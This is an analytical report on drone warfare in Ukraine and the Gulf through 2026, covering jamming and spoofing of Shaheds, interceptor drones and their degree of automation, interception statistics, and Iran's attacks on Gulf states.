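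Jamming stops a drone's navigation receiver from producing a position, so the drone has to rely on its motion sensors. Their errors grow with time, but the drone may still come down near its target. Spoofing makes the receiver calculate a false position, and the autopilot then steers to correct an error that does not exist. *Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024) reports a Euronews interview with John Hardie, a Russia analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Hardie said that Russia had fitted a receiver that could recognise attempted jamming, but that spoofing was "more subtle".

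Ukraine's main spoofing system, Pokrova, covers wide areas and also affects civilians. During attacks, phones in Ukraine have shown their users' location as Russia or Belarus, and the General Staff has advised people to turn off automatic time updates.

Russia did the same to Ukraine. The accuracy of US-supplied Excalibur artillery shells, which are guided by satellite, fell from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri.

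### How many drones Ukraine's jammers stopped

The Ukrainian Air Force lists some drones in its morning reports as "locationally lost", meaning that they neither hit a target nor were shot down. On 2 October 2024 it listed 23 of 105 drones this way, or 22 percent. Two months later the figure was 50 of 110, or 45 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) totals the reports from 1 March to 12 May 2025. Of the 7,974 drones Russia launched, Ukraine shot down 4,188 and listed 2,785, or 35 percent, as lost, while 999 hit their targets.

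The Ukrainian Air Force does not credit all "locationally lost" drones to electronic warfare, though news reports often do. Its spokesman Ilia Yevlash explained in OBOZ.UA's *Locationally lost drone* (2024) that such a drone may also have been badly made or have run out of fuel. The people counting see only a dot disappear from a radar screen. The lost share rose while Russia was increasing its launches. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* counts a rise from about 130 launches a week to a peak of about 1,100 within six months. Factories expanding that fast may well have produced more defective drones.

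Decoys are a bigger problem for the count. Russia mixes its Shaheds with cheap imitations meant to waste the defenders' ammunition. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, estimates that these made up about 41 percent of launches in 2025. If that share also held in the spring, roughly 3,270 of the 7,974 drones were decoys, which is more than the number lost. The published totals therefore cannot rule out that every lost drone was a decoy, though nobody suggests this. And if regional commands ignored drones that passed through, as Yelizarov described, some may have dropped out of the records while still flying.

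There is some independent evidence that the spoofing worked. The Belarusian Hajun Project, a monitoring group, counted 9 Russian drones entering Belarus in July 2024, 49 in October and 151 in November. Nearly all of the November drones were Shaheds. Moscow had no reason to send drones there. But 151 is only about 6 percent of the 2,500 or more that President Zelenskyy said Russia launched that month. The Belarus count therefore confirms that spoofing diverted drones, but not how many it diverted in total, and the 2,785 lost in spring 2025 is best read as an upper limit on what electronic warfare stopped without help from guns or missiles.

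Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, made the much larger claim in Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems* that electronic warfare neutralises more than half of all aerial targets. Those targets probably include the small radio-controlled drones that the Ground Forces face every day, so the figure should not be applied to Shaheds.

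### Better antennas, new frequencies and a cable

Russia's main response to the jamming of Shaheds was a better antenna. Interference usually comes from a few directions on the ground, while satellite signals come from many points in the sky. An antenna with several elements can compare the signals reaching each one and suppress those coming from the direction of the interference. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov explained in dev.ua's *A military expert explained how Shahed kamikaze drones counteract Ukrainian electronic warfare* that an antenna with more elements can resist more sources of interference.

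The Shahed's antennas grew from 8 elements to 16, and in March 2025 Ukrainians found a Chinese-made 16-element antenna on a Russian drone, according to Militarnyi's *Does Russia have another manufacturer of “Kometa”?* (2025). By November, Russia had altered the airframe to fit the antennas inside, Beskrestnov reported in NV's *Russia's upgraded Shahed drones now harder to suppress* (2025). Ukraine's Air Force acknowledged in Ukrinform's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with new tech, EW protection* that it now needed more jamming stations to stop one drone, though it still considered jamming effective.

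The share of launched drones that reached their targets rose as the antennas improved. Anokhin puts it at about 3 percent in January and February 2025, 9 percent in March and between 11 and 19 percent in every later month. Anokhin attributes the rise partly to the 16-element antennas, but also to shorter routes to targets near the front and cameras that let operators adjust the course. The hit rate was usually much lower in the largest raids than in attacks by 100 to 200 drones, so the choice of target mattered as well. These figures are not enough to determine how much of the rise was due to the antennas.

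At the front, jamming mostly targeted the radio links of first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how jammers shrank during 2023 from systems on heavy trucks to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a vehicle or a soldier could carry. Crews listened for the frequency a drone was using and jammed it, so pilots switched to another. Radios that change frequency through software made this faster for both sides, and a jammer might not work against new drones a month later.

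A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam or detect. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) credits Russia with using such drones first. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine had experimented with them from 2022 but struggled to make them in quantity, and Russia increased its production from November 2024. The fibre makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly. Typical Russian models reach 10 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of 50 or more.

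Electronic warfare still matters because most short-range drones use radio, and a Shahed that flies hundreds of kilometres cannot trail a fibre-optic cable. Kostiuk and colleagues overstate when they write in their summary that fibre-optic drones made the electronic warfare race "obsolete". In their chapter on the subject, they call electronic warfare essential to an army's survival.

### Why jamming led to autonomy

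If a drone has to fly further than a cable allows, the remaining option is to make it less dependent on its radio link. An onboard computer can correct the route by comparing the camera's view with stored images, or use terminal guidance to steer the drone to a target the pilot chose before the signal failed.

Suppose a skilled pilot hits the target half the time without jamming but only one time in ten against good jammers, while onboard guidance software hits one time in three either way. An army should then pay for pilots when the radio is clear and for the software once its opponent has good jammers, even if the software has not improved. Russia and Ukraine both jammed heavily, so both had this incentive to adopt onboard guidance, and it grew as the other side's jammers improved.

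Companies also had reasons besides jamming to develop aiming software. Kostiuk and colleagues report that in 2024 even simple versions had higher hit rates than manual control, and the software also makes the job easier for a tired or inexperienced pilot. Companies would have developed it in a war without jammers, though probably more slowly.

In most of the cases that Kostiuk and colleagues examined, the software navigates, recognises or follows objects, and a person still decides whether to use lethal force. But if the link is already lost in the last seconds before impact, that person cannot call off the attack. Pressure from jamming therefore removes human control first in those final seconds, when a mistake is hardest to correct.

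The original Shahed flew to fixed coordinates with nobody controlling it after launch. In August 2025 Ukrainian intelligence described a version with a camera and mobile-network modems, which could allow an operator to correct its course. Anokhin reports that a growing share of Shahed-type drones carry cameras and radio modems. This equipment allows more human control, but it also relies on a link that Ukraine can attack. In early 2026 reports appeared that Russian attack drones were using Starlink, the American satellite internet service. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, had imposed restrictions at Ukraine's request by 1 February, with a plan to let only verified terminals connect.

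### How long an update took

Much of Ukraine's speed came from people outside the military hierarchy. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* traces the country's military AI to volunteer projects between 2014 and 2022, and attributes the lack of an overall strategy to weak management and inexperienced political leaders. Without a strategy, soldiers, repair crews and engineers could talk directly, and a workshop could change a design without waiting for a ministry to rewrite its requirements. But this also led to poor coordination. Kostiuk and colleagues find the same problem in Ukraine's electronic warfare, which is far less centralised than Russia's.

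The government later built institutions around these contacts. The Ministry of Digital Transformation created Brave1, an agency that gives more than 2,000 start-ups and smaller firms a single place to deal with the state. It awards grants, finds investors and helps companies onto the lists from which the military buys. Units also earn points for recorded strikes and can exchange them for drones and electronic warfare equipment on the online Brave1 Market, according to the website of the President of Ukraine. This gives front-line units a say in what the state buys, and a maker whose jammer no longer works should soon see its orders fall.

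Sources usually describe the pace of change in general terms. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons can become outdated "within weeks", and the Moshe Dayan Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, writes that technologies and tactics change from month to month. The pace varied more widely in cases with known dates. The engineers behind ePPO had the idea in March 2022 and released the app that spring. By their account, its reports helped to engage a cruise missile eight days later. The Starlink restrictions followed within about a month of the first reports that year. Eight months passed between the discovery of the 16-element antenna and the reports of an airframe altered to hold such antennas. More than two years passed between Ukraine's first fibre-optic experiments and large-scale production, which Russia reached first.

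Software and access rules can change in weeks, while new hardware takes months and mass production can take years. Brave1 and direct contact with the front make it faster to find out what is needed. They help less with funding and with the supply of motors, chips and batteries, much of which comes from China. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that the Ukrainian government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms makers could produce.

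## Interceptor drones and how much of their work is automated, 2024 to 2026

Jamming still left Ukraine with thousands of Shaheds to shoot down, and its gun crews gradually became unable to reach them as the drones flew higher. Drones that had mostly flown below 1 kilometre began to cross the front line at 2 to 3 kilometres, according to the Ukrainian military's 7th Air Assault Corps. Some climbed to 13,000 feet (about 4 kilometres), according to Jack Watling's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, published by RUSI. Missiles could still reach them, but a large raid could overwhelm a battery. In one attack Watling describes, 75 drones came at a Patriot system one after another. The defenders shot down 73, but the attack still damaged the Patriot. *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine turned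 to interceptor drones because Russia's raids were using up Western missiles faster than allies could replace them.

The first interceptor drones were ordinary first-person-view drones. In February 2024 soldiers from a territorial defence brigade used one to shoot down a Russian fixed-wing attack drone, according to RBC-Ukraine. By that summer Ukrainian pilots were hunting slow reconnaissance aircraft this way in larger numbers, but their drones could not climb fast enough to catch Shaheds reliably. Companies therefore designed new interceptors, many with a bullet-shaped body and four propellers. The Ukrainian company Wild Hornets tested its first Sting in late 2024 and destroyed a Shahed with one the following spring, according to Business Insider's *Top Ukrainian Interceptor Drone Maker Learned Faster Not Always Better* (2026).

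### Four types compared

The figures in the table come mostly from the makers. The main collections of them are *What Is Ukraine's Interceptor, One of the World's Most In-Demand Drones?*, Query's article for the state-run UNITED24 Media, and Butterworth-Hayes's survey for the trade site Unmanned Airspace. The Bullet's price comes from the Dignitas Fund, a non-profit, and *The U.S. and Gulf states have made repeated requests* (Kullab and Arhirova, 2026) gives its output. The P1-Sun's reach is that of its newest version, the JetKiller, which *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV* (Rozouvan, 2026) described in July.

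| Type and maker | Top speed | Reach | Price | Guidance | Monthly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sting (Wild Hornets) | 280–343 km/h | 25–37 km | $1,000–2,500 | Pilot; software can lock on at the end | More than 10,000 |
| P1-Sun (SkyFall) | 300–450 km/h | 30 km | About $1,000 | Pilot; optional AI targeting | Capacity of up to 50,000 |
| Octopus (UK and Ukraine) | 300 km/h | 30 km | No figure; "price competitive" with a Geran, says Watling | Automatic terminal guidance | 1,000 planned from February 2026 |
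| Bullet (General Cherry) | About 310 km/h | 17–20 km | $1,900 | Pilot; AI recognition on some models | Capacity of "tens of thousands", all models |

Some of the ranges reflect different versions. Early Stings could exceed 320 km/h, but the military told Wild Hornets that flight time mattered too, so the company gave up some speed. The current model flies at about 280 km/h and can stay up for more than 20 minutes. The highest figure for the P1-Sun, 450 km/h, is doubtful because SkyFall presented the newer JetKiller as faster than the standard P1-Sun but gave its top speed as 370 km/h.

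Production claims need the same care, because Ukraine may not be able to use all the interceptor drones it can build. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) says the country made 100,000 of them in 2025. *Ukraine’s drone masters eye Iran war to kickstart export ambitions*, by Balmforth and Hunder, cites government figures showing that it made 40,000 in January 2026 alone, which is fewer than SkyFall says it could build by itself. Ukraine's forces flew only about 6,300 interceptor drone sorties the next month. Manufacturers told Kullab and Arhirova that they had a surplus of drones, and that training crews and connecting the drones to radar were harder than building them.

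### From warning to impact

An interception begins when software sends a track from the sensor network to the crews' tablets. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) describes one such tablet near Kyiv, on which a circle marks the unit's airspace and a red marker shows an approaching drone. People watch the screen and decide which crew should respond to each drone.

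Crews usually set up their antennas, monitors and controls earlier in the evening, as Newsday observed with a Sting team in December 2025. Someone must safely arm the warhead before the pilot launches the drone. People normally do nearly all of this work, so much of the delay between warning and launch depends on how quickly they act.

During the climb the pilot watches a monitor or wears video goggles, but at first the camera shows nothing useful. The Bullet's camera can recognise a target at up to 600 metres, according to Butterworth-Hayes, while the target may be 15 kilometres away at launch. Until about the last half-kilometre, the pilot steers by the radar track. This is why Taras Tymochko, who runs the interceptor drone programme at the Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive, told Balmforth and Hunder that placing radars correctly and coordinating them across units mattered even more than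 flying skill.

Once the attacking drone comes into view, the pilot has to recognise it, and some models have software that helps. The Zerov-8, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, can highlight a suspected Shahed on the pilot's screen and keep tracking it. The pilot chooses the direction of approach, then either steers into the target or hands over to terminal guidance. Afterwards a person checks the result. A crew that misses can try again if the battery lasts and the target is slow enough, and it can land an unused Sting.

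### What terminal guidance does

Terminal guidance relies on a camera, a small computer and the drone's flight controls. A recognition model searches each image for something that looks like the target. A tracking program then follows that part of the image from one frame to the next, so the search doesn't have to restart when thin cloud briefly hides part of the target. The software estimates where the target is heading and adjusts the drone's course to meet it, many times a second, until impact.

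The software needs no radio link to do this. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that this has become more useful since Russia began fitting jammers to its Shaheds. Watling says that image recognition significantly improves the Octopus's chance of a hit. Image recognition works less well near the ground, where trees and buildings clutter the picture and the supporting radars have trouble staying connected. Russia responded to interceptor drones partly by flying its own drones low again.

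Makers and officials often describe much more automation than this. *Next-generation interceptors*, an announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system that automates "95%" of an interception, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed. The operator follows the targets, selects one and gives the command to attack. The software then flies the drone to the target, identifies it and attacks. The ministry says the system has passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region. It is not obvious what the 95% measures. If it is a share of steps or time, it reveals little about human control, because the remaining 5% includes the decision to attack. The German company Tytan Technologies goes further and says it designed its interceptor drone to be fully autonomous from detection to strike (Hall, Clover and Pitel, 2025, *Military briefing*).

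Hall and his co-authors found in September 2025 that, in everyday use, people piloted most interceptor drones, with some automation of target recognition and the final approach. Terminal guidance had only recently reached interceptor drones when Censor.NET published *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, though dozens of companies were working on it. In June 2026, Varenikova reported in the New York Times that interceptor drones had made "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November. By the military's count, interceptor drones destroyed about 3,800 aircraft of all types in February and March alone. Even if "dozens" meant 99, and all those strikes came in those two months, AI would have assisted in fewer than 3 percent of the kills.

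That contrast fits CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which finds that AI in Ukraine usually performs single functions, such as recognition or navigation, and seldom the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target. The Octopus, which has automatic terminal guidance as standard, is the most automated of the four types in the table. Manufacturers can easily advertise the optional features on the others as autonomy, but crews may never switch them on.

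### Why speed and delay favour automation

A simple calculation shows what a crew gains from reacting faster. Suppose an attacking drone flies straight towards a site at speed v, and the defenders first detect it at distance D. After a delay t, they launch an interceptor drone from the site at speed u. During the delay the attacker covers vt, and the two then close the remaining gap at their combined speed. They meet at this distance from the site:

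x = u × (D − vt) / (u + v)

If a Shahed flying at 185 km/h is detected 30 kilometres from a defended site, and an interceptor drone takes off from the site two minutes later at 300 km/h, the Shahed will have covered 6.2 kilometres by then, leaving 23.8. The two close at 485 km/h and meet almost three minutes after the launch, 14.7 kilometres from the site. A jet-powered drone at 400 km/h would cover 13.3 kilometres in the same two minutes, and the interceptor would meet it 7.1 kilometres from the site. The table shows how the results change when one assumption is varied at a time.

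| Attacker's speed | Interceptor drone's speed | First detected at | Launch delay | They meet at | Time left if it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h | 300 km/h | 30 km | 2 min | 14.7 km | 4 min 47 s |
| 400 km/h | 300 km/h | 30 km | 2 min | 7.1 km | 1 min 4 s |
| 400 km/h | 400 km/h | 30 km | 2 min | 8.3 km | 1 min 15 s |
| 400 km/h | 300 km/h | 30 km | 30 s | 11.4 km | 1 min 43 s |
| 400 km/h | 300 km/h | 60 km | 2 min | 20.0 km | 3 min |
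| 600 km/h | 300 km/h | 30 km | 2 min | 3.3 km | 20 s |

In the first two cases, a miss matters much more against the jet-powered drone than against the Shahed. The interceptor is 115 km/h faster than the Shahed, so if it is 2 kilometres behind after turning round, it catches up in about a minute, while the Shahed is still well short of the site. Alternatively, a second crew can take another two minutes to launch and still meet the Shahed 5.3 kilometres from the site. The jet-powered drone is 100 km/h faster than the interceptor, so the interceptor cannot catch it from behind, and the drone reaches the site before a second crew with the same delay can launch.

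Cutting the launch delay from two minutes to 30 seconds helps more in this example than making the interceptor drone 100 km/h faster. Software can save much of that time by assigning the target and launching as soon as a person approves. Removing the approval step could save a little more, which creates pressure to reduce human control. But earlier detection helps most. If radar detects the jet-powered drone at 60 kilometres, the meeting point moves out to 20 kilometres, even with the same slow crew and interceptor. A state that wants a person to approve each launch can therefore use better sensors to give that person more time, up to the limit of the interceptor's reach.

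A faster target also gives the pilot less time on the final approach. A pilot who first recognises a Shahed at 600 metres and meets it head-on has about 4.5 seconds until impact, compared with about three for the jet-powered drone. Approaching the Shahed from behind gives the pilot nearly 19 seconds. That approach doesn't work against a faster drone, so the pilot has to react quickly or leave the steering to software.

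The example omits some things that would make the task harder. It assumes that the interceptor drone flies directly at the target without a separate climb, but Butterworth-Hayes lists a Ukrainian model that needs 23 seconds to rise 1 kilometre, or about a minute and a half to reach 4 kilometres. Attackers also change course, and they may not be heading for the site with the crew. Watling notes that because interceptor drones have a short reach, a defender must either spread them along the whole route or risk the enemy flying round them. A small country lacks the hundreds of kilometres over which Ukraine can thin out a raid.

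Large raids and a shortage of pilots add to the pressure to automate. One person can deal with only a limited number of targets a minute, as Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* points out, and an attacker can always send more. SkyFall's head of autonomy told DroneXL (2026) that skilled pilots were scarcer than drones. A Wild Hornets instructor told Business Insider that someone who already flies first-person-view drones can learn the Sting in about a week. Experience takes longer, and in April 2026 the then commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said crews needed more training, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026).

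Automation and remote control are both ways to make better use of scarce pilots. In March 2026 Wild Hornets announced a system that lets a pilot fly a Sting from hundreds of miles away. The best pilots can then work wherever a raid arrives, and each drone still has a human at the controls. But the system depends on a long-distance communications link, which terminal guidance does not need in the last seconds.

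### Results against ordinary Shaheds

Most performance figures come from Ukrainian commanders, officials or manufacturers, who all have an interest in reporting good results. Outsiders can check very little. The figures are still useful when several cover the same month, as they do for February 2026.

In February, interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones of various types, Syrskyi said in Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. They accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds destroyed around the capital. Nationwide, the Air Force put their share of all drone kills at 30 percent, according to Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, calculated that Ukraine stopped 87 percent of long-range drones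 that month and missed 658, which implies that it stopped about 4,400. The 1,500 interceptor kills would be 34 percent of that total, reasonably close to the Air Force's figure, although the counts cover slightly different drones.

Success per launch is harder to establish. Syrskyi's totals work out to about one kill for every four sorties. The security council claims a "mission success rate" above 60 percent. Serhiy Sternenko, an activist who raises money for the Sting, put its effectiveness at 70 percent, a figure that Hall et al. could not verify. Wild Hornets told Business Insider that some teams exceed 90 percent.

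These numbers may measure different things. Max Enders of Tytan said that Ukraine's air defence forces need three interceptor drones for each Shahed. If each drone has a 24 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.76³, or 56 percent. A "mission" of three launches would then succeed almost as often as the security council claims. The total of 6,300 may also include flights that never found a target. The lower figure is safer for planning because it comes from a count of sorties and kills. Even at that rate, the method is cheap. Each kill takes an average of 4.2 Stings, which at $2,100 each cost about $8,800, a quarter of the price of a $35,000 Shahed, before the cost of crews and radars.

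Sorties and kills both rose by nearly 55 percent in March, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine boosts drone interception rate by 55%, army chief says* (2026). Ukraine therefore destroyed more drones because it flew more sorties, with the same success rate. The published totals for April and May are difficult to reconcile. Business Insider credits the Sting interceptor alone with some 1,500 Shahed-type drones in April. Syrskyi put the total for all of Ukraine's "small" air defence at just over 2,100, including more than 500 by helicopter crews. If both are right, all the other interceptor drones and every gun crew together destroyed only about 100. Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s small air defense network downs 3,500 drones in May* attributes the kills to the whole network in its headline but to interceptor drones in its text.

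Weather and experience affect the results, but none of these totals separates their effects. A pilot who depends on a camera cannot attack a target hidden by cloud or fog, and Syrskyi mentioned difficult weather even when reporting February's success. Wild Hornets' range for its crews suggests that skill matters a lot. If the best teams exceed 90 percent while the national average is near 24 percent, many crews must be doing much worse, unless the company leaves out flights that Syrskyi counts.

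### Jet-powered drones

By late spring Ukraine seemed to be winning this contest, but Russia then turned to jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 of them in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. President Zelenskyy said that Russia launched 2,730 in September and that Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of those.

Ukraine's results have improved since. In October it neutralised 66 percent of jet-powered drones and 89 percent of conventional ones, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). These rates and the announcement's totals imply that about 60 percent of the 6,473 drones launched that month had jet engines. In the last full week of November the rates were 77 and 91 percent, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet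 Shaheds in a week* (2026). On 6 December the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put them at 80 percent for jet-powered drones and, depending on the weather, 95 to 100 percent for conventional ones, according to Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones* (2026).

The percentages overstate the improvement for people on the ground, because Ukraine was stopping a much larger share of jet-powered drones but Russia was also launching many more. In September, about 41 a day got past Ukraine's defences. In the November week, Vivdych counted 255 that Ukraine had not shot down, or 36 a day.

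Interceptor drones do not account for most of the improvement. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters shot down 40 percent of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroyed, and that missiles for the fighters were in short supply. Missiles, guns, electronic warfare and interceptor drones accounted for the rest. Heavy machine guns are of little use against jet-powered drones. Volodymyr Serdiuk, who commands the unit near Kyiv with the tablet, told the Associated Press that the drones moved too fast for a "proper lock". His crew spent a night in September watching them pass overhead, too high and too fast for its guns.

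Eight manufacturers said in the winter of 2025–26 that their interceptor drones were ready for jet-powered targets, but combat proved them wrong, according to *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (Mukhina, 2026). SkyFall's JetKiller relied on the assumption that a Geran could reach about 400 km/h but not sustain it, so the interceptor could strike when the Geran slowed down. By October the Russian drones were flying at nearly 600 km/h, according to *Russia's jet drones fly near 600 km/h now* (Vivdych, 2026), and Ukraine was building simulators to train pilots for speeds of 900 km/h. At 370 km/h, the JetKiller can intercept a drone flying at 600 km/h only if the drone is coming towards it.

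Manufacturers are introducing newer designs. General Cherry has added a chemical accelerator to the Bullet for short bursts of speed. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H* (2026) reports that one unit destroyed five targets with five Bars interceptor drones. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a weapon that hits 60 percent of the time would hit all five targets in about one in thirteen such engagements, and a state outlet is likely to publicise the best result. Wild Hornets finished the first stage of combat tests of its own anti-jet model in early December, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones* (2026). Manufacturers told the Associated Press in the autumn that building enough of the new models and training pilots could take up to six months.

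### Combat data and who can use it

A recognition model mainly needs the drone's camera video from each interception attempt. People mark the target in thousands of frames, and a training program adjusts the model until its marks match theirs. Engineers then test the model on videos that weren't used in training and load it onto the drone's small computer. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) reports that developers trained the P1-Sun's guidance on more than 10,000 videos of other drones intercepting Shaheds. It adds that the system now destroys Shaheds "nearly every time", which is hard to reconcile with the dozens of assisted strikes Varenikova reported a month earlier.

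A large archive also has gaps. If the videos show mostly successful interceptions, the model learns mainly from the weather, angles and heights at which human pilots already did well, and less from failures in fog or close to the ground, where pilots most need help. Recordings of propeller-driven Shaheds are of limited use for recognising jet-powered ones, which have a different outline and cross the picture much faster.

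Ukraine restricts foreign access to its drone technology and expertise. In November 2025 its General Staff ordered units not to publish images or videos of interceptor drones, according to C-UAS Hub's *Saudi arms company reported to have signed deal for Ukrainian interceptors*. In the same article, Bohdan Popov, an analyst at a defence consultancy, warned that some private manufacturers wanted to steal the technology, not just buy it. Zelenskyy has insisted that governments, not companies, agree any arms sales, and foreign buyers need Kyiv's backing to get Ukrainian soldiers as instructors. Access to combat recordings probably requires similar permission.

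Allies generally get access to the recordings through joint work, though the exact terms of use are harder to establish. The German company Tytan has tested its interceptor drones with the Ukrainian military, which gives it results from real raids. The Danish company Terma is developing an AI-guided interceptor drone with Ukraine's Odd Systems and is contributing sensor technology. The Associated Press described planned co-production with American and European firms as an exchange of Ukrainian designs and data for Western money and manufacturing capacity.

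Such arrangements can be slow even between close partners. The Octopus was ready for mass production at the start of 2025, and factories had capacity from February. Watling reports that legal and bureaucratic problems over intellectual property within the Ukrainian government then delayed production until the autumn, through a summer of severe Russian raids. He adds that resolving these problems may speed up later partnerships.

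A supplier can also share the benefit of its data by providing a trained model instead of the recordings. The buyer then depends on the supplier for updates unless it has its own recordings.

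## Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 and the cost of stopping them

The Gulf states had years of warning about cheap drones before Iran attacked them in 2026. In 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi energy facilities, including the oil-processing plant at Abqaiq (Al-Mohanadi, 2026, *Gulf states can contain the threat from Iran and Israel*). In January 2022, the Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi with the same mix of weapons. According to the Middle East Institute, Saudi Arabia, also under Houthi fire, ran so short of Patriot missiles that the United States arranged for other Gulf states, probably Qatar and Kuwait, to give it some that March.

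The Gulf states responded mainly by buying more interceptor missiles. The Stimson Center reports that by 2025 Qatar had added the Norwegian NASAMS system to its Patriots, and Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were acquiring South Korea's KM-SAM. The region also had some Russian Pantsir systems for short-range defence against drones. In June 2025 Qatar's Patriots reportedly stopped nearly all the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Al Udeid, a large American air base, but the attack did not test the defences against drones.

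Guns received less attention. In 2023, Germany and the United States bought a total of 75 Gepards, German anti-aircraft guns from the 1970s, from Qatar and Jordan for Ukraine, according to Missile Matters, a newsletter on missile warfare. Ukrainian experts rate the Gepard as the best weapon against Shaheds, according to *Fences Not F-35s* (Roberts, 2026). Missile Matters adds that the Gulf states wanted specialised counter-drone systems before the war but bought them too slowly. If so, lack of demand does not fully explain why they failed to copy Ukraine. Roberts blames their reliance on American protection, their habit of copying American forces and a taste for prestigious weapons.

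### The war from February to December

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and against Arab states that host American forces. Roberts counts more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in its opening salvos. The Jerusalem Post reported that Kuwaiti air defenders mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 1 March, during heavy Iranian fire.

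Iran's rate of fire then fell by more than 90 percent, while a larger share of its weapons hit something. Roberts gives three possible reasons, and the evidence does not yet show which of them apply. American and Israeli strikes may have destroyed launchers and stockpiles, Iran may have switched to poorly defended targets such as hotels and ports, or it may have decided to wear the defenders down slowly.

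Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire that began on 8 April. Gulf states reported 141 missiles and drones on its first day, though Iran denied launching any. The large barrages stopped, but occasional attacks continued. In early June an Iranian drone killed at least one person at Kuwait's main airport, according to Stephen N R's *What triggered the deadly US-Iran escalation?*. The two sides signed a preliminary agreement that month. It collapsed in July after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliatory American strikes. President Trump declared the ceasefire "over" on 8 July. Ten days later Iran hit a Kuwaiti power and desalination plant and fired a ballistic missile at an American base in Saudi Arabia, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026).

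The war continued at a lower intensity in the autumn. On 18 November Iran attacked Kuwait for the first time since September, and Bahrain reported being attacked for the third time in a week, according to *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (Alashray, 2026). By 6 December the talks between Washington and Tehran had stalled. *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues) reports that the Houthis and Saudi Arabia were exchanging fire almost daily, and that the Houthis hit an office tower in central Riyadh that day.

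### What Iran fired and what it hit

The totals in the table run to 9 April and come from the Turkish news agency Anadolu's tally of official figures, published in Global Village Space's *Iran targeted 7 Arab countries with 6,413 missiles, drones*. Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states* (2026) provides the split for Jordan and most of the places attacked, with additions from Roberts and from the conflict monitor ACLED (2026). The interception rates are calculated from government figures that Mills (2026) collected for Reuters in the first days of the war.

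| Country | Missiles | Drones | Share stopped in the first days | Main places attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 563 | 2,256 | 92% of ballistic missiles, 93% of drones | Dubai's port area, an aluminium factory, an early-warning radar |
| Kuwait | 369 | 848 | No separate count of misses | Airport, Ali Al Salem air base, refineries, desalination plants |
| Saudi Arabia | At least 104 | At least 916 | No figures | Prince Sultan Air Base, Shaybah oil field, Ras Tanura refinery |
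| Bahrain | 194 | 515 | No separate count of misses | US Fifth Fleet support office, Bapco refinery, airport, a data centre |
| Qatar | At least 227 | At least 111 | 97% of ballistic missiles, 62% of drones | Al Udeid air base, an early-warning radar |
| Jordan | 166 | 125 | No figures | Muwaffaq al Salti air base |
| Oman | None reported | At least 19 | No figures | Ports of Duqm and Salalah |

The Emirati figures are the most complete, but sources differ on whether they count weapons fired or weapons intercepted. Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* reports that Iran fired around 550 missiles and more than 2,200 drones. Anadolu gives nearly the same totals for weapons the Emirates intercepted. Some weapons got through, so the two counts cannot both be exact.

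In the first days of the war, the Emirates detected 812 drones, 57 of which fell on its territory. Only one of 186 ballistic missiles landed there, because most of those the defenders missed fell into the sea. If the same share of all 2,256 drones got through, about 7 percent, then about 160 landed in the Emirates. The true number may be higher, because Iran's hit rate rose later. By early April the attacks had killed 13 people in the Emirates and injured 217, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad.

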